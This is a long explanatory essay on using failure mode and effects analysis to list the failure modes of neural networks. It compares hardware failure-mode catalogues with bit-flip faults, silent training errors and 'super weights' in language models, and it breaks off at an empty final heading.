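# Listing the failure modes of neural networks with FMEA, and judging whether the list is complete

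## How FMEA works and what it means for one to be complete

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a system's parts could fail, and what would happen if they did, before the system goes into service. The analyst divides the system into components, lists the ways each can fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. Engineers have used FMEA for decades on aircraft, cars and power stations, and more recently on hospital procedures.

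An FMEA produces a long table, and anyone who relies on it will want to know whether something is missing. Analysts can answer this fairly well for a machine made of standard parts, because manufacturers and users have kept records of how such parts fail. For a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI systems, it is not obvious what the components are. It is therefore unclear whether an analyst can carry out an FMEA on a neural network at all, and what would justify calling the result complete.

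### One row of a worksheet

Analysts record an FMEA on a worksheet that has one row for each failure mode, meaning each manner in which a component can fail to do what is required of it. Take an electric kettle. One of its components is the switch that cuts the power when the water boils, and a row for that switch might look like this (the entries and scores are invented):

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
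| Component | Shut-off switch |
| Function | Cut power to the heating element when the water boils |
| Failure mode | Does not open when the water boils |
| Cause | Arcing has welded the contacts together |
| Local effect | Current keeps flowing through the switch |
| Effect one level up | Heating element stays on |
| End effect | Kettle boils dry and overheats, with a risk of fire |
| Means of detection | User may notice the steam; no alarm |
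| Severity, occurrence, detection (1 to 10) | 9, 3, 7 |
| Action | Add a thermal fuse that works independently of the switch |

An FMEA states the function before the failure mode because a failure can only be defined against a requirement. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers usually call MIL-STD-1629A, requires the contractor to define failure for each output using performance parameters and allowable limits. If the kettle's limit is thirty seconds of boiling, a switch that opens after twenty-five is slow but has not failed.

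The three scores record how bad the failure is, how often it occurs and how likely it is to go undetected (so a 7 for detection is a poor mark). Many industries use scales of this kind, but the Department of Defense sorts failures into four severity categories, from catastrophic (death or the loss of the aircraft, tank or ship) to minor (unscheduled repairs). When nobody has failure rates, it is also hard to find a basis for the scores.

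The analyst fills in each row as though that failure were the only one in the system. If nobody would notice the failure, the analyst also has to ask what a second failure would do in combination with it. For example, the thermal fuse in the last line of the table needs rows of its own once it is in the design. A fuse that can no longer melt would go unnoticed until the switch stuck.

### Fault, cause, failure mode and effect

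People often use "fault", "failure" and "failure mode" interchangeably, and the standards do not fully agree on their definitions. In most safety engineering, a fault is an abnormal condition inside an item that can lead it to fail. For example, pitted switch contacts in a kettle are a fault, though the kettle may work normally for months. The failure is the event that occurs when the contacts stick. The failure mode is how the switch fails, in this case "does not open", regardless of the cause or effect. BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the British edition of the international standard IEC 60812, defines the term as the "manner in which failure occurs" and marks the older phrase "fault mode" as deprecated.

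A cause is whatever started the failure. For the Department of Defense, causes include physical and chemical processes, design defects, poor quality and the use of a part for something it does not suit. An effect is a consequence for how something operates, and the worksheet has separate columns for effects on the item itself, the next level up and the whole system.

Whether an event is called a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level at which the analyst is working. The kettle's switch is itself a small system, with contacts, a spring and a strip of metal that bends when hot. On a worksheet for the switch, "contacts welded" is a failure mode of the contacts and "switch does not open" is its effect. On a worksheet for the heating circuit, "switch does not open" is the failure mode, the welded contacts are its cause, and "element stays on" is its effect. On a worksheet for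 the whole kettle, "element stays on" is a failure mode. Because the effect at one level is the failure mode at the next, an FMEA can trace the consequences of a welded contact up to a kitchen fire.

A list of failures is hard to use unless it keeps to one level at a time. A list of AI failures that includes both "biased training data" and "wrong diagnosis" mixes a cause with an end effect. Nobody can check such a list for gaps, because it is unclear what belongs on it.

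### Origins and variants

The method comes from US military reliability work. IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* traces the first formal procedure to MIL-P-1629, a military document from 1949. The 1980 military standard is a later revision of that document. The Reliability Analysis Center, a Pentagon-sponsored clearing house for reliability data, reported in its 1993 guide *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* that the vast majority of such analyses followed the military standard. By then the method had spread to spaceflight, civil aviation and car making.

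Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) adds a second step to FMEA. After listing the failure modes and their effects, the analyst ranks the failure modes by a combination of severity and probability. BSI now uses "FMEA" to cover both, and uses "FMECA" only when the analyst has ranked the failure modes by importance.

Design FMEA and process FMEA differ in what goes in the first column. A design FMEA lists the parts or functions of a product, while a process FMEA lists the steps by which people and machines make or do something. The title of the automotive standard SAE J1739, as NASA cites it in a draft procedure, includes both types and gives manufacturing and assembly as the processes. In a process FMEA for the kettle, "fit the switch" would be a step, and "fitted upside down" would be one of its failure modes.

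A design FMEA can start from physical items or from functions. The Department of Defense recommends listing physical items when engineers can identify each one from the drawings. When they can't, or when the system is too complex, it recommends starting from functions and treating each output as the thing that can fail. The 1980 standard excludes software. BSI includes software and human action, and its worked examples range from paint spraying to a program that calculates blood sugar. BSI's scope therefore permits an FMEA of a neural network, though this isn't evidence that the method works on one.

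### The two halves of a completeness claim

The claim that an FMEA is complete, that no failure mode that matters is missing from it, has two halves:

- Every component is on the list.
- Every failure mode of each component is on the list.

For a kettle, an analyst can largely confirm that every component is included by checking the worksheet against the parts list and drawings. The Department of Defense supports this check with block diagrams, a uniform numbering system, and a rule that the final report must list every item the analyst left out and give the reason. The list should also include the connections between parts. The *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns that subsystems from different contractors, each sound by itself, can show new failure modes when joined.

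The second half of the claim is harder because no drawing shows a part's failure modes. The military standard gives a minimum checklist. For each output, the analyst asks whether it could start too early, fail to start when required, be intermittent, fail to stop when required, be lost during operation, or degrade. Applying the checklist to the kettle switch adds new rows, such as the switch opening early and leaving the water lukewarm, or the switch flickering. But the seventh and last entry is "other unique failure conditions", and the analyst has to decide what belongs there.

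The standard is also inconsistent about which failures an analysis must cover. Its foreword gives the objective as identifying all modes of failure. Later, it requires documenting all "probable" failures, then identifying all "potential" ones and, in the worksheet instructions, all "predictable" ones. A list that omits a failure nobody could have predicted is therefore incomplete under the foreword's wording, but can still be complete under the worksheet instructions.

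Vesely and colleagues write that for any system of some complexity, identifying every component failure mode, singly and in combination, becomes impossible, and that "exhaustiveness in the analysis is a luxury that we cannot afford." Their example is a system of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Experience with this type of amplifier suggests that 90% of failures are open circuits, 5% are short circuits, and the remaining 5% belong to 28 other modes. An open circuit in one amplifier does no harm, since the other carries on, but a short circuit in either brings down the system. Nobody has worked out what the 28 other modes do, so the analysts count them all as critical. Short circuits contribute 0.00005 per amplifier and the 28 other modes together contribute the same, so the system has a 0.0002 chance of failing from a single cause. Leaving out the 28 modes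 would halve that figure.

This is a sensible way to treat modes that nobody has studied, but it depends on knowing, from experience with that kind of amplifier, that at most 5% of failures fall outside the two familiar modes. For hardware, engineers take such figures from failure-mode libraries, which catalogue how each type of part has failed before. Without such a record, they can't put a limit on the share of failures that belongs under "other".

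Making the first of the two halves easier can also make the second harder. An analyst who treats the whole kettle as a single component finishes the first half immediately, but must then think of every way a kettle can go wrong with no structure to help. Dividing the kettle more finely makes each component easier to think about, until the pieces are so small that nobody can say what any one of them is for.

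### Why a safety case needs the claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. An FMEA can supply some of that evidence. Each row lists a failure mode and the control that deals with it, and tests can show that the control works.

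If every row of an FMEA is in order, the listed failures are under control. Concluding that the system is safe also requires the completeness claim, which is that the list includes every failure that matters. If that claim is false, the rest of the evidence can be accurate and still support the wrong conclusion.

Leaving events out of an analysis matters more as the engineering improves, as an example from Vesely and colleagues shows. An analyst draws a boundary around a system and considers the events inside it, which have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, but ignores events just outside it with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The designers then duplicate the equipment inside, so that two independent failures have to coincide, and the calculated risk drops to 1 in 1,000,000. The real risk is still around 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, because the ignored events now dominate. The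 boundary in this example leaves out components, but a missing failure mode in a listed component would have the same effect. Vesely and colleagues say that very low figures only mean that the system will fail in some way the analyst did not consider.

### What a neural network is, for this purpose

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, called weights. The basic unit is the neuron, which takes several input numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the total through a simple fixed function *f*:

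*y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)*

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces a score for each possible label.

People choose the arrangement of the layers, the training data and a measure of error, but a training program sets the weights. It runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a great many times. The finished network may have billions of weights, and no engineer has written a specification for any of them. The kettle's designer can say what the switch is for, but nobody could have said before training what the 400th neuron of the sixth layer would be for. Finding out afterwards takes research, and there may be no answer.

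According to the National Academies, data specify the correct functioning of a machine-learned component, but always incompletely, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the component behaves smoothly, meaning that an input between two training cases will get a response between theirs. This assumption can fail even when nothing has broken. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear, although every neuron was computing exactly what training had set it to compute.

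General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, don't have a stated job in the sense that an image classifier does. Developers train them on a wide range of text and then tune them to follow instructions, and users bring whatever tasks they like, from debugging code to asking about a rash. If a failure mode is a way of not doing what is required, the analyst must decide what to enter under "component" and "function" on the worksheet before listing any failure modes, and for these models that is already difficult.

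## How hardware failure-mode lists are built and why engineers rely on them

An analyst working on an electronic circuit can take most of the failure modes from a failure-mode library, which often gives the share of a part's failures that each mode accounts for. Some libraries are based on counts of how real parts have failed. Others list faults that a standards committee has agreed designers should consider.

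### Counting how parts have failed

One long-running series began with the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions* (1991), which engineers call FMD-91. The Center pooled about 50 sources, mostly published reports, followed by maintenance records and laboratory analyses of failed parts. It valued the laboratory analyses most because an engineer has examined the part and confirmed how it failed, while a maintenance record contains only what the repair technician wrote down. The fourth book in the series, Quanterion's *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions 2016* (2015), adds more than 990,000 records, ten times as many as the previous edition contained.

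Each source uses its own terms, so the compilers first sort the reported failures into a common set of modes for each type of part. For relays, which are switches operated by a small current, the Reliability Analysis Center merged "contact failure", "high contact resistance" and "fails to close" under the heading "fails to trip". It lists 55% of relay failures as "fails to trip", 26% as "spurious trip" and 19% as "short". For film resistors, which limit current, it lists 59% of failures as open circuit, 36% as change in resistance and 5% as short circuit. The Center says it derived these figures subjectively from its data, using engineering judgment.

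The shares also depend on how the compilers combine their sources. In 1991 the Center weighted every source equally, partly because it judged many of the sources with the most failures to be less credible than the small ones. Quanterion instead weights each source by the number of failures in it.

The choice of method can change the result considerably, as an invented example in the 1991 book shows. One source attributes 60% of failures to one mode, a second attributes 20%, and a third counted 12 such failures out of 18, or 67%. Averaging the three percentages gives 49%. Quanterion's rule adds counts instead, and converts a source that supplies only percentages to the smallest counts that fit them. The first source becomes 6 failures out of 10 and the second becomes 1 out of 5. Adding the third source's 12 out of 18 gives 19 out of 33, or 58%.

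Rare failures tend to drop out of the lists. Both books show at most seven modes in the main list for each part, on the grounds that more would be impractical in an FMECA. They also set aside failures with an unknown cause and failures that came from misuse. Quanterion's sample entry for actuators, the devices that move something such as a valve, counts 33 failures, but the percentages in the main list are based on only 16 of them. "Jammed/stuck" is one of the modes left out of the main list. It has no percentage because the source that reported it didn't give a frequency. An analyst who copied only the main list would therefore miss jammed actuators.

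Quanterion also warns that many entries come from a single source, and that the real shares vary with the part's age, quality and surroundings. Old figures stay in use for a long time. PTC's *Component Description*, a guide to a commercial reliability program, gives the same breakdown of failures for a general fuse as the 1991 book: 49% "fails to open", 43% "slow to open" and 8% "premature open".

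Analysts use these catalogues despite their flaws because a rough count of past failures is much better than none. They can find modes in it that they might not have thought of, and use it to put some limit on how much could fall under "other". The two-amplifier calculation in the *Fault Tree Handbook* depended on such a limit.

### Agreeing which faults to consider

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft revision of ISO 13849-2, lists faults for the mechanical, pneumatic, hydraulic and electrical parts of machine controls. These lists come from "experience and consensus" among safety specialists rather than a pooled count of failures. The car industry has comparable fault tables in part 5 of ISO 26262, its standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, and the international standard IEC 61709 covers failure modes of electronic components.

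An agreed list saves the designer and the inspector from having to argue about every fault. ISO lets a designer adapt its lists to a particular machine, but the designer has to justify and document any changes. It also calls the lists non-exhaustive, so a designer who follows them exactly meets the standard without showing that no faults are missing.

These standards also permit fault exclusion, a recorded decision to leave a known fault out of the analysis because the design makes it sufficiently unlikely. DOLD's *Fault exclusion*, a glossary entry from a safety relay maker, describes it as a compromise between the safety requirements and the theoretical possibility that the fault occurs. For example, Texas Instruments publishes failure data for a chip with an isolation barrier, a layer that keeps a dangerous voltage on one side away from the circuits on the other. The data lists five failure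 modes whose shares add up to 100%, the largest being "no output" at 35%. It does not list a short circuit across the barrier, which Texas Instruments says engineers can exclude under a standard for electric drives if the design meets certain requirements, such as a minimum insulation rating.

With fault exclusion, a list can be complete without a row for every possible fault, as long as every known fault has either a row or a written reason for not having one. A reviewer can check that reason, and can reopen the question if someone later uses the chip in a way that breaks the requirements. If the analyst never thought of a fault, the reviewer has no written reason to check.

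### From a parts list to a failure list

Suppose the kettle from the earlier example has an electronic shut-off in place of its mechanical switch. A control chip senses the water temperature and sends a signal through a film resistor to a transistor. The transistor passes current through the coil of a relay, and while that current flows, the relay's contacts stay closed and the element heats the water. When the water boils, the chip drops its signal and the relay should open. Using the 1991 shares for the three parts between the chip and the element, the analyst gets eight rows:

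| Part | Failure mode | Share of the part's failures | Effect on the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film resistor | Open | 59% | Transistor never switches on; water stays cold |
| Film resistor | Change in resistance | 36% | Relay may not close reliably; heating is erratic |
| Film resistor | Short | 5% | Too much current reaches the transistor and may damage it |
| Transistor | Short | 73% | Relay stays closed; kettle boils dry |
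| Transistor | Open | 27% | Relay never closes; water stays cold |
| Relay | Fails to trip | 55% | Contacts do not close; water stays cold |
| Relay | Spurious trip | 26% | Heating cuts in and out |
| Relay | Short | 19% | If the short is across the contacts, kettle boils dry |

The analyst copied the second and third columns but had to work out the fourth from the circuit diagram. Two of the catalogue entries aren't precise enough for this circuit. "Short" for a relay could mean a short across the contacts, which leaves the element on, or a short in the coil, which leaves it off. "Fails to trip" includes "contact failure", which might cover contacts that have welded shut as well as those that no longer conduct. A careful analyst would split both rows or assume the worse meaning.

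The list also needs rows for the circuit board that holds the parts and for the board's connector. The Reliability Analysis Center lists open and short for the board, and open, poor contact and short for the connector, which brings the total to thirteen rows. After adding the control chip and the element itself, the analyst could check the worksheet against the drawing to confirm that every item has its rows. The work would take an afternoon, and another engineer using the same catalogue would produce largely the same list.

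### Adding detection with FMEDA

Many of the failures in the table would do no harm if the kettle detected them and switched itself off some other way. Failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) extends the worksheet to measure how well a system detects its own failures. William Goble and other engineers began developing the method in the late 1980s, and it is now a common way to assess safety electronics. For each failure mode, the analyst adds a failure rate, a judgment on whether the failure is safe or dangerous, and an estimate of whether the system's automatic tests would detect it.

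The rate for each mode is the part's overall failure rate multiplied by that mode's share. Say that, in a billion hours of use, the resistor fails 2 times, the transistor 10 times and the relay 100 times (these rates are invented). Three of the eight rows are dangerous, if the analyst assumes that the relay shorts across its contacts and that a shorted resistor ends up destroying the transistor:

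- Transistor short: 73% of 10, or 7.3
- Relay short: 19% of 100, or 19
- Resistor short: 5% of 2, or 0.1

The dangerous failure rate is therefore 26.4 per billion hours. Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of that rate which the automatic tests detect:

*diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures*

Suppose the chip checks for voltage on the relay's coil after turning off its signal. This test detects a shorted transistor but not welded contacts, so its coverage is 7.3 ÷ 26.4, or 28%. Checking for voltage at the heating element instead would detect both and raise coverage above 99%. The chip also needs a second way to cut the power, because detecting a fault does not stop the kettle from boiling dry.

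A designer can use this calculation to choose between two tests before anyone builds the kettle. But a dangerous failure mode that nobody listed is missing from both the top and bottom of the fraction. If a tenth of the relay's "fails to trip" failures were actually welded contacts, the dangerous rate would be 31.9 and the first test's coverage would be 23%, but the worksheet would still show 28%.

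### Five conditions for a usable list

The kettle analysis worked because resistors, transistors and relays meet five conditions that engineers usually take for granted and that make a list of failure modes usable. These conditions are inferred from hardware practice and do not appear in any standard, but engineers can use them to test whether something else, such as a layer of a neural network, could serve as a component in an FMEA.

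1. The same type of unit recurs across many systems. A film resistor in a kettle is much like a film resistor in a radio, so failures in radios are evidence about kettles. Quanterion's *FMD-2016 Part Descriptions* (2024) divides parts so finely that fire-hose adapters, microphone adapters and adapters for welders' masks are separate entries. The finer the division, the fewer failures there are to count in each entry, and Quanterion advises analysts to use a broader category when the narrow one has too little data.
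2. The unit has a specification that defines failure. If a manufacturer sells a resistor as 1,000 ohms give or take 5%, one that has drifted to 1,100 ohms has failed, and any two engineers with a meter will agree on that.
3. People have observed many units of this type failing. The shares in a catalogue are counts of past failures, and a mode that has never come up in a large number of failures is probably rare under similar conditions of use.
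4. An analyst can trace the failure of one unit at a time. With the resistor open and everything else in order, the analyst can follow the circuit diagram to a kettle full of cold water.
5. The units together make up the whole system. When every item on the drawing has its rows, including boards and connectors, no part of the machine is left that could fail without being on the list.

The first three conditions make a library possible. The fourth lets the analyst fill in the effects, and the fifth connects a list of part failures to a claim about the whole machine.

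The 1991 catalogue has an entry for "Software", for which the early conditions do not hold. It lists the failure modes as design changes (46%), design errors (41%), user error (7%) and documentation error (6%). These are causes of failure rather than ways of failing, so an analyst who entered "design errors" on a worksheet would have no particular effect to trace. The entry was compiled as carefully as the others, but two programs are not examples of the same type of part, as two resistors are, so there was little to pool except the reasons why people had to fix the programs.

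Human operators are another difficult case. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) reports that most data on human error come from controlled laboratory studies and very little from real operations. It also reports that more than twenty years of work on models for predicting human error had led to no consensus on a method or on a shared database. The third condition was not met because, although people make plenty of mistakes, nobody had systematically recorded them along with their circumstances.

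### What part-by-part lists miss in hardware

Even when all five conditions hold, a part-by-part list covers only some of the ways a machine can cause harm. The most obvious gap is combinations of failures, because the analyst assumes that each failure happens alone. Analysts assume this partly to keep the work manageable. If a board has 500 parts with three failure modes each, a team can work through the 1,500 single failures, but not the more than 1.1 million pairs of failures in different parts.

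Ignoring pairs of failures is reasonable when failures are rare and independent, because two are then very unlikely to coincide. It is less reasonable when the first failure can go unnoticed, as when the kettle's thermal fuse fails to open. That failure mode accounts for about half of fuse failures, according to the shares quoted above.

A single cause can also make several units fail, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the kettle's designer adds a second relay in series, so that both have to stick before the element stays on. At 19 shorts per billion hours, the chance that one relay shorts during 10,000 hours of use is about 1 in 5,000. If the relays fail independently, the chance that both short is about 1 in 28 million. If only 5% of shorts have a cause that affects both relays, the chance is about 1 in 105,000, more than 250 times higher, but the relays' FMEA rows are the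 same.

Harry Jones (2012), in a paper for NASA, divides common cause failures into two types, which call for different remedies. In a common event failure, a single outside event, such as a power surge, disables several units. A spare relay kept in a drawer would survive the surge. In a common mode failure, units fail in the same way for the same reason, though not necessarily at the same time. If the manufacturer made a batch of relays with poor contacts, a spare from that batch has the same defect as the relay it replaces.

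Design errors are another gap. If the kettle's designer chooses a resistor of the wrong value, every kettle can misbehave even though the resistors all meet their specification. A catalogue is little help here, because its compilers deliberately remove failures caused by using a part wrongly. Texas Instruments, for instance, says its percentages leave out failures due to misuse or overstress. The percentages therefore describe how a part fails when the designer has used it properly, and the analyst has to check the design separately.

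A catalogue also records past failures, so it has little on new technology. ISO's draft adds an annex on soft errors to the previous edition, from 2012. A soft error is a change in stored data that leaves the chip undamaged, as when radiation flips a bit in memory. The draft also adds a table of transmission errors, which matter more as machine controls send more of their signals over data networks. The older fault lists would not have prompted an engineer to add soft errors to the worksheet, although chips could lose bits before 2012 and an engineer who knew about the problem could have added it.

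Finally, people can be harmed even when no part has failed. A kettle that boils and switches off as specified can still scald a child who pulls on the cord. The car industry uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a shortcoming in specification or performance that can cause harm in this way. An FMEA that starts from broken parts has no row for it. Human error is a large part of the problem, and the Department of Defense handbook attributes up to 70% of operational failures to it.

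Reliability engineers know these limits and say nobody should use FMEA by itself. The Reliability Analysis Center describes FMECA as a tool to "supplement and support other engineering tasks". Engineers use fault tree analysis to work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and sneak circuit analysis to find unintended paths through which current can flow even though every part works. A German guide to machine safety from IFA (2017), a research institute for occupational safety, covers component reliability and diagnostic coverage together with software safety and measures against design faults and common-cause failures.

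This is a good reply for hardware, where the other methods exist and have long records of their own. The failure list still matters, though, because the methods share information. An engineer who builds a fault tree usually takes its lowest-level events from the same catalogues and worksheets, so a failure mode missing from the library will probably be missing from the tree. The reply also means that even a complete hardware FMEA covers only single failures of known parts, in ways that such parts have failed before or that a committee has thought of, apart from those excluded for a stated reason.

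## Weights, neurons and layers as components

The obvious components of a neural network are its weights, neurons and layers, which are already named in its program. An analyst can study failures in which the computer stores or calculates a number wrongly, and failures in which every number is exactly what training made it but the output is still wrong. FMEA works fairly well for corrupted numbers because engineers can say what has failed, but it is much less useful when the numbers are intact.

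### When the hardware corrupts a number

A computer stores each weight as a short string of bits, so only a few things can go wrong with it. A bit can flip, or it can stick at 0 or 1. The processor can also return a wrong result from correct inputs.

This list is finite but very long. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion possible single-bit flips and about 6 × 10²¹ pairs of flips. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports that its fault-injection tool takes about 0.9 seconds to run one short prompt with one fault. At that speed, testing every single-bit flip on one prompt would take one GPU (the type of processor that runs most large models) more than 3,000 years.

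Analysts therefore have to group the flips, and the most useful grouping is by the position of the bit. Many models use bfloat16, a number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and seven for the fraction, which sets its exact value within that scale. For a weight of 0.5, the result of a flip depends on the position as follows:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
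|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.504 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for how flipping an exponent bit changes a number. With the bits numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), flipping bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^*j*), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same amount. In a weight of 0.5, the top exponent bit is 0, so flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The next bit down is 1, so flipping it divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, leaving it close to zero.

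Experiments show the same pattern. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per trial in three open language models, each with 4 to 9 billion weights, and tested them on 13 tasks that included science questions, school mathematics and programming. Some flips hit stored weights, and others hit activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks that needed longer answers.

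These averages don't show how much the effect depends on which bit flips. When Huang and colleagues always flipped the top exponent bit, one model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 84% to 63%. With other bits flipped, accuracy was as high as 92.89%, above the model's score with no fault, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Those runs used float16. Bfloat16, which has a larger exponent, was the most fragile of the formats they compared, because a larger exponent lets one flip do more damage.

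In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits while training a small model. Only flips in exponent bits measurably affected how well the model predicted text. Flipping the sign bit had no noticeable effect, although *V-ABFT* (2026) rates sign-bit flips as moderately harmful.

An analyst can shorten the list further with fault exclusion. *ReaLM* (2025), for example, leaves out memory faults on the grounds that error-correcting codes deal with them. Altenbernd and colleagues note that the usual codes repair one flipped bit and detect two, but can miss three or more and do nothing about errors that arise during a calculation. Huang and colleagues kept single bit flips in memory on their list because not every GPU has full protection. A reviewer would want to know which hardware the model will run on before accepting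 the exclusion.

### Silent errors in training

Hardware faults can do more lasting harm during training, because the damage can end up in the weights. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result and raises no alarm. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite two reports of how often this happens. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training one model to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

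Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they made such errors. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one, using software that gives identical results on any two healthy machines, so any difference had to come from the hardware. One machine got almost 3% of the values from its attention layers wrong, while three made no errors in that test. Within a single training step, the error in the weight adjustment was at most about 5% of the size of the correct adjustment. Over many steps, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy one, but the models predicted text about equally well. On some machines, later fine-tuning produced sudden jumps in the model's error, and a few of these jumps ruined the model.

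The location of an error also affects whether anyone notices it. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at 1% of the training steps in two small language models, targeting a different part of the network in each run. Errors in the feed-forward layers and several other parts caused a large jump in training error that later steps mostly repaired. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine the earlier words a model attends to, caused only a small jump but left the most damage at the end of training. On an FMEA worksheet, the same fault would need a worse detection score in the queries and keys than elsewhere. Xia and colleagues propose calculating the queries and keys twice and comparing the results. Together with their other checks, this slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

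Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors made while a network is computing its output, as these were, had little lasting influence on training. The team corrupted individual processor instructions in a different model, so the two results are hard to compare directly. Still, an analyst should hesitate to copy either result into a worksheet for a third model.

### Super weights

Some weights matter far more than others, a difference that grouping flips by bit position ignores. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. Its average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Setting 7,000 other unusually large weights to zero instead lowered accuracy by less than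 one point. Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. With that single weight set to zero, the model's top prediction was "the", at 9%.

Yu and colleagues could explain only part of this. The weight produces one very large activation in an early layer, and connections that bypass the later layers carry it through the rest of the network. When the researchers removed the weight but restored that activation by hand, average accuracy recovered only to about 50%, so the weight must also matter in some other way.

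Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. In five of them they zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located, and all five lost the ability to predict text. In the other five they zeroed two of the largest weights, and nothing measurable changed. Those five models may still have super weights, because a super weight need not be among the largest. Yu and colleagues found theirs by searching for spikes in the activations, and the one in Llama-7B is not that model's largest weight.

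A hardware fault could have the same effect as deleting a super weight, because a flip in the second exponent bit shrinks an ordinary bfloat16 weight almost to zero. Random testing would probably miss this, since 100,000 random flips in a 7-billion-weight model would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of hitting one particular weight. A worksheet row listing such flips as doing little harm would be correct for nearly every weight but would miss the disastrous effect of a flip in the super weight. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller model. In 26 of 500 trials, randomly scattered flips made the model's predictions collapse, and in some of those trials a single flip reproduced the collapse.

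### What a worksheet for corrupted numbers covers

Apart from super weights, corrupted numbers meet the five conditions for a usable list fairly well. Bits in memory and multiplications on a GPU recur in every model. Their specification is exact, since a weight should hold the value in the released file, and a checksum can confirm whether it does. Engineers have observed a great many of these faults, but they injected most of them on purpose, which shows what a fault does but not how often it happens. They can trace one fault at a time by running the model with it in place.

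The list can also cover the whole system if the analyst includes the rest of the computation as well as the weights. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted individual GPU instructions in six language models and sorted the outcomes into no change, a changed output with no warning, and a crash. An analyst who listed only wrong weights could easily leave out the crashes.

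The result is an FMEA of the computer, with the network as the program running on it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) make a similar point in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of how the car industry's safety standard applies to machine learning. They conclude that a neuron randomly changing its connections in service is an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network.

### When every number is right and the answer is wrong

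The classifier that took snow as evidence of a bear had no corrupted numbers, and a checksum over its weights would have passed. To see why an analyst can't point to a failed component, suppose that one neuron decides whether a photograph shows a bear or a dog:

*score = 2 × snow + 3 × bear shape − 1*

Each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and a positive score means "bear". The neuron gets three cases right: a bear on snow scores 4, a bear on grass scores 2, and a dog on grass scores −1. But a dog on snow scores 1, so the output is "bear". Lowering the weight on snow from 2 to 0.5 corrects this without changing the other three answers. Lowering the constant from −1 to −2.5 does the same, so there is no fact about whether the weight or the constant failed.

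An analyst has far more ways to assign blame in a full network, because many different sets of weights produce the same behavior. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with their connections, the weights in those positions change but the output stays the same. Salay and colleagues add that training twice on the same data can produce networks that behave alike but have very different weights. Ma and colleagues found that the weights of models trained on faulty machines drifted from those of a model trained on a healthy machine. If each weight had one correct value, the drifted weights would have failed, even though these models predicted text about as well.

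According to Salay and colleagues, the automotive standard assumes that engineers can check each part against a specification and trace the result up to the hazards. A neural network has a training set instead, which gives examples of what the whole network should do but doesn't specify any particular weight. An analyst could treat the value that training gave a weight as its specification, as a checksum does, but by that standard nothing in the bear classifier failed.

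Neurons have no individual specification either. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) states that an analytical model of a network's reliability would need definitions of its failure modes, and that the way the network's elements depend on one another makes this "extremely complicated". The paper instead relies on injecting faults and measuring the output, so the analyst is again working with corrupted numbers.

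Without a specification, the other conditions are also hard to meet. A weight in one model has no obvious counterpart in the next. The super weight of Llama-7B is in layer 2, at row 3968 and column 7003 of a particular matrix. In its successor, Llama 2 7B, the super weight is in layer 1, at row 2533 and column 7890. Nobody can compile a library of failure counts for intact weights, because there is no agreement on what it means for an intact weight to fail. The weights and their connections do make up the whole network, as the fifth condition requires, but listing them all is of little use when none has an agreed failure mode.

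### Removing one part at a time

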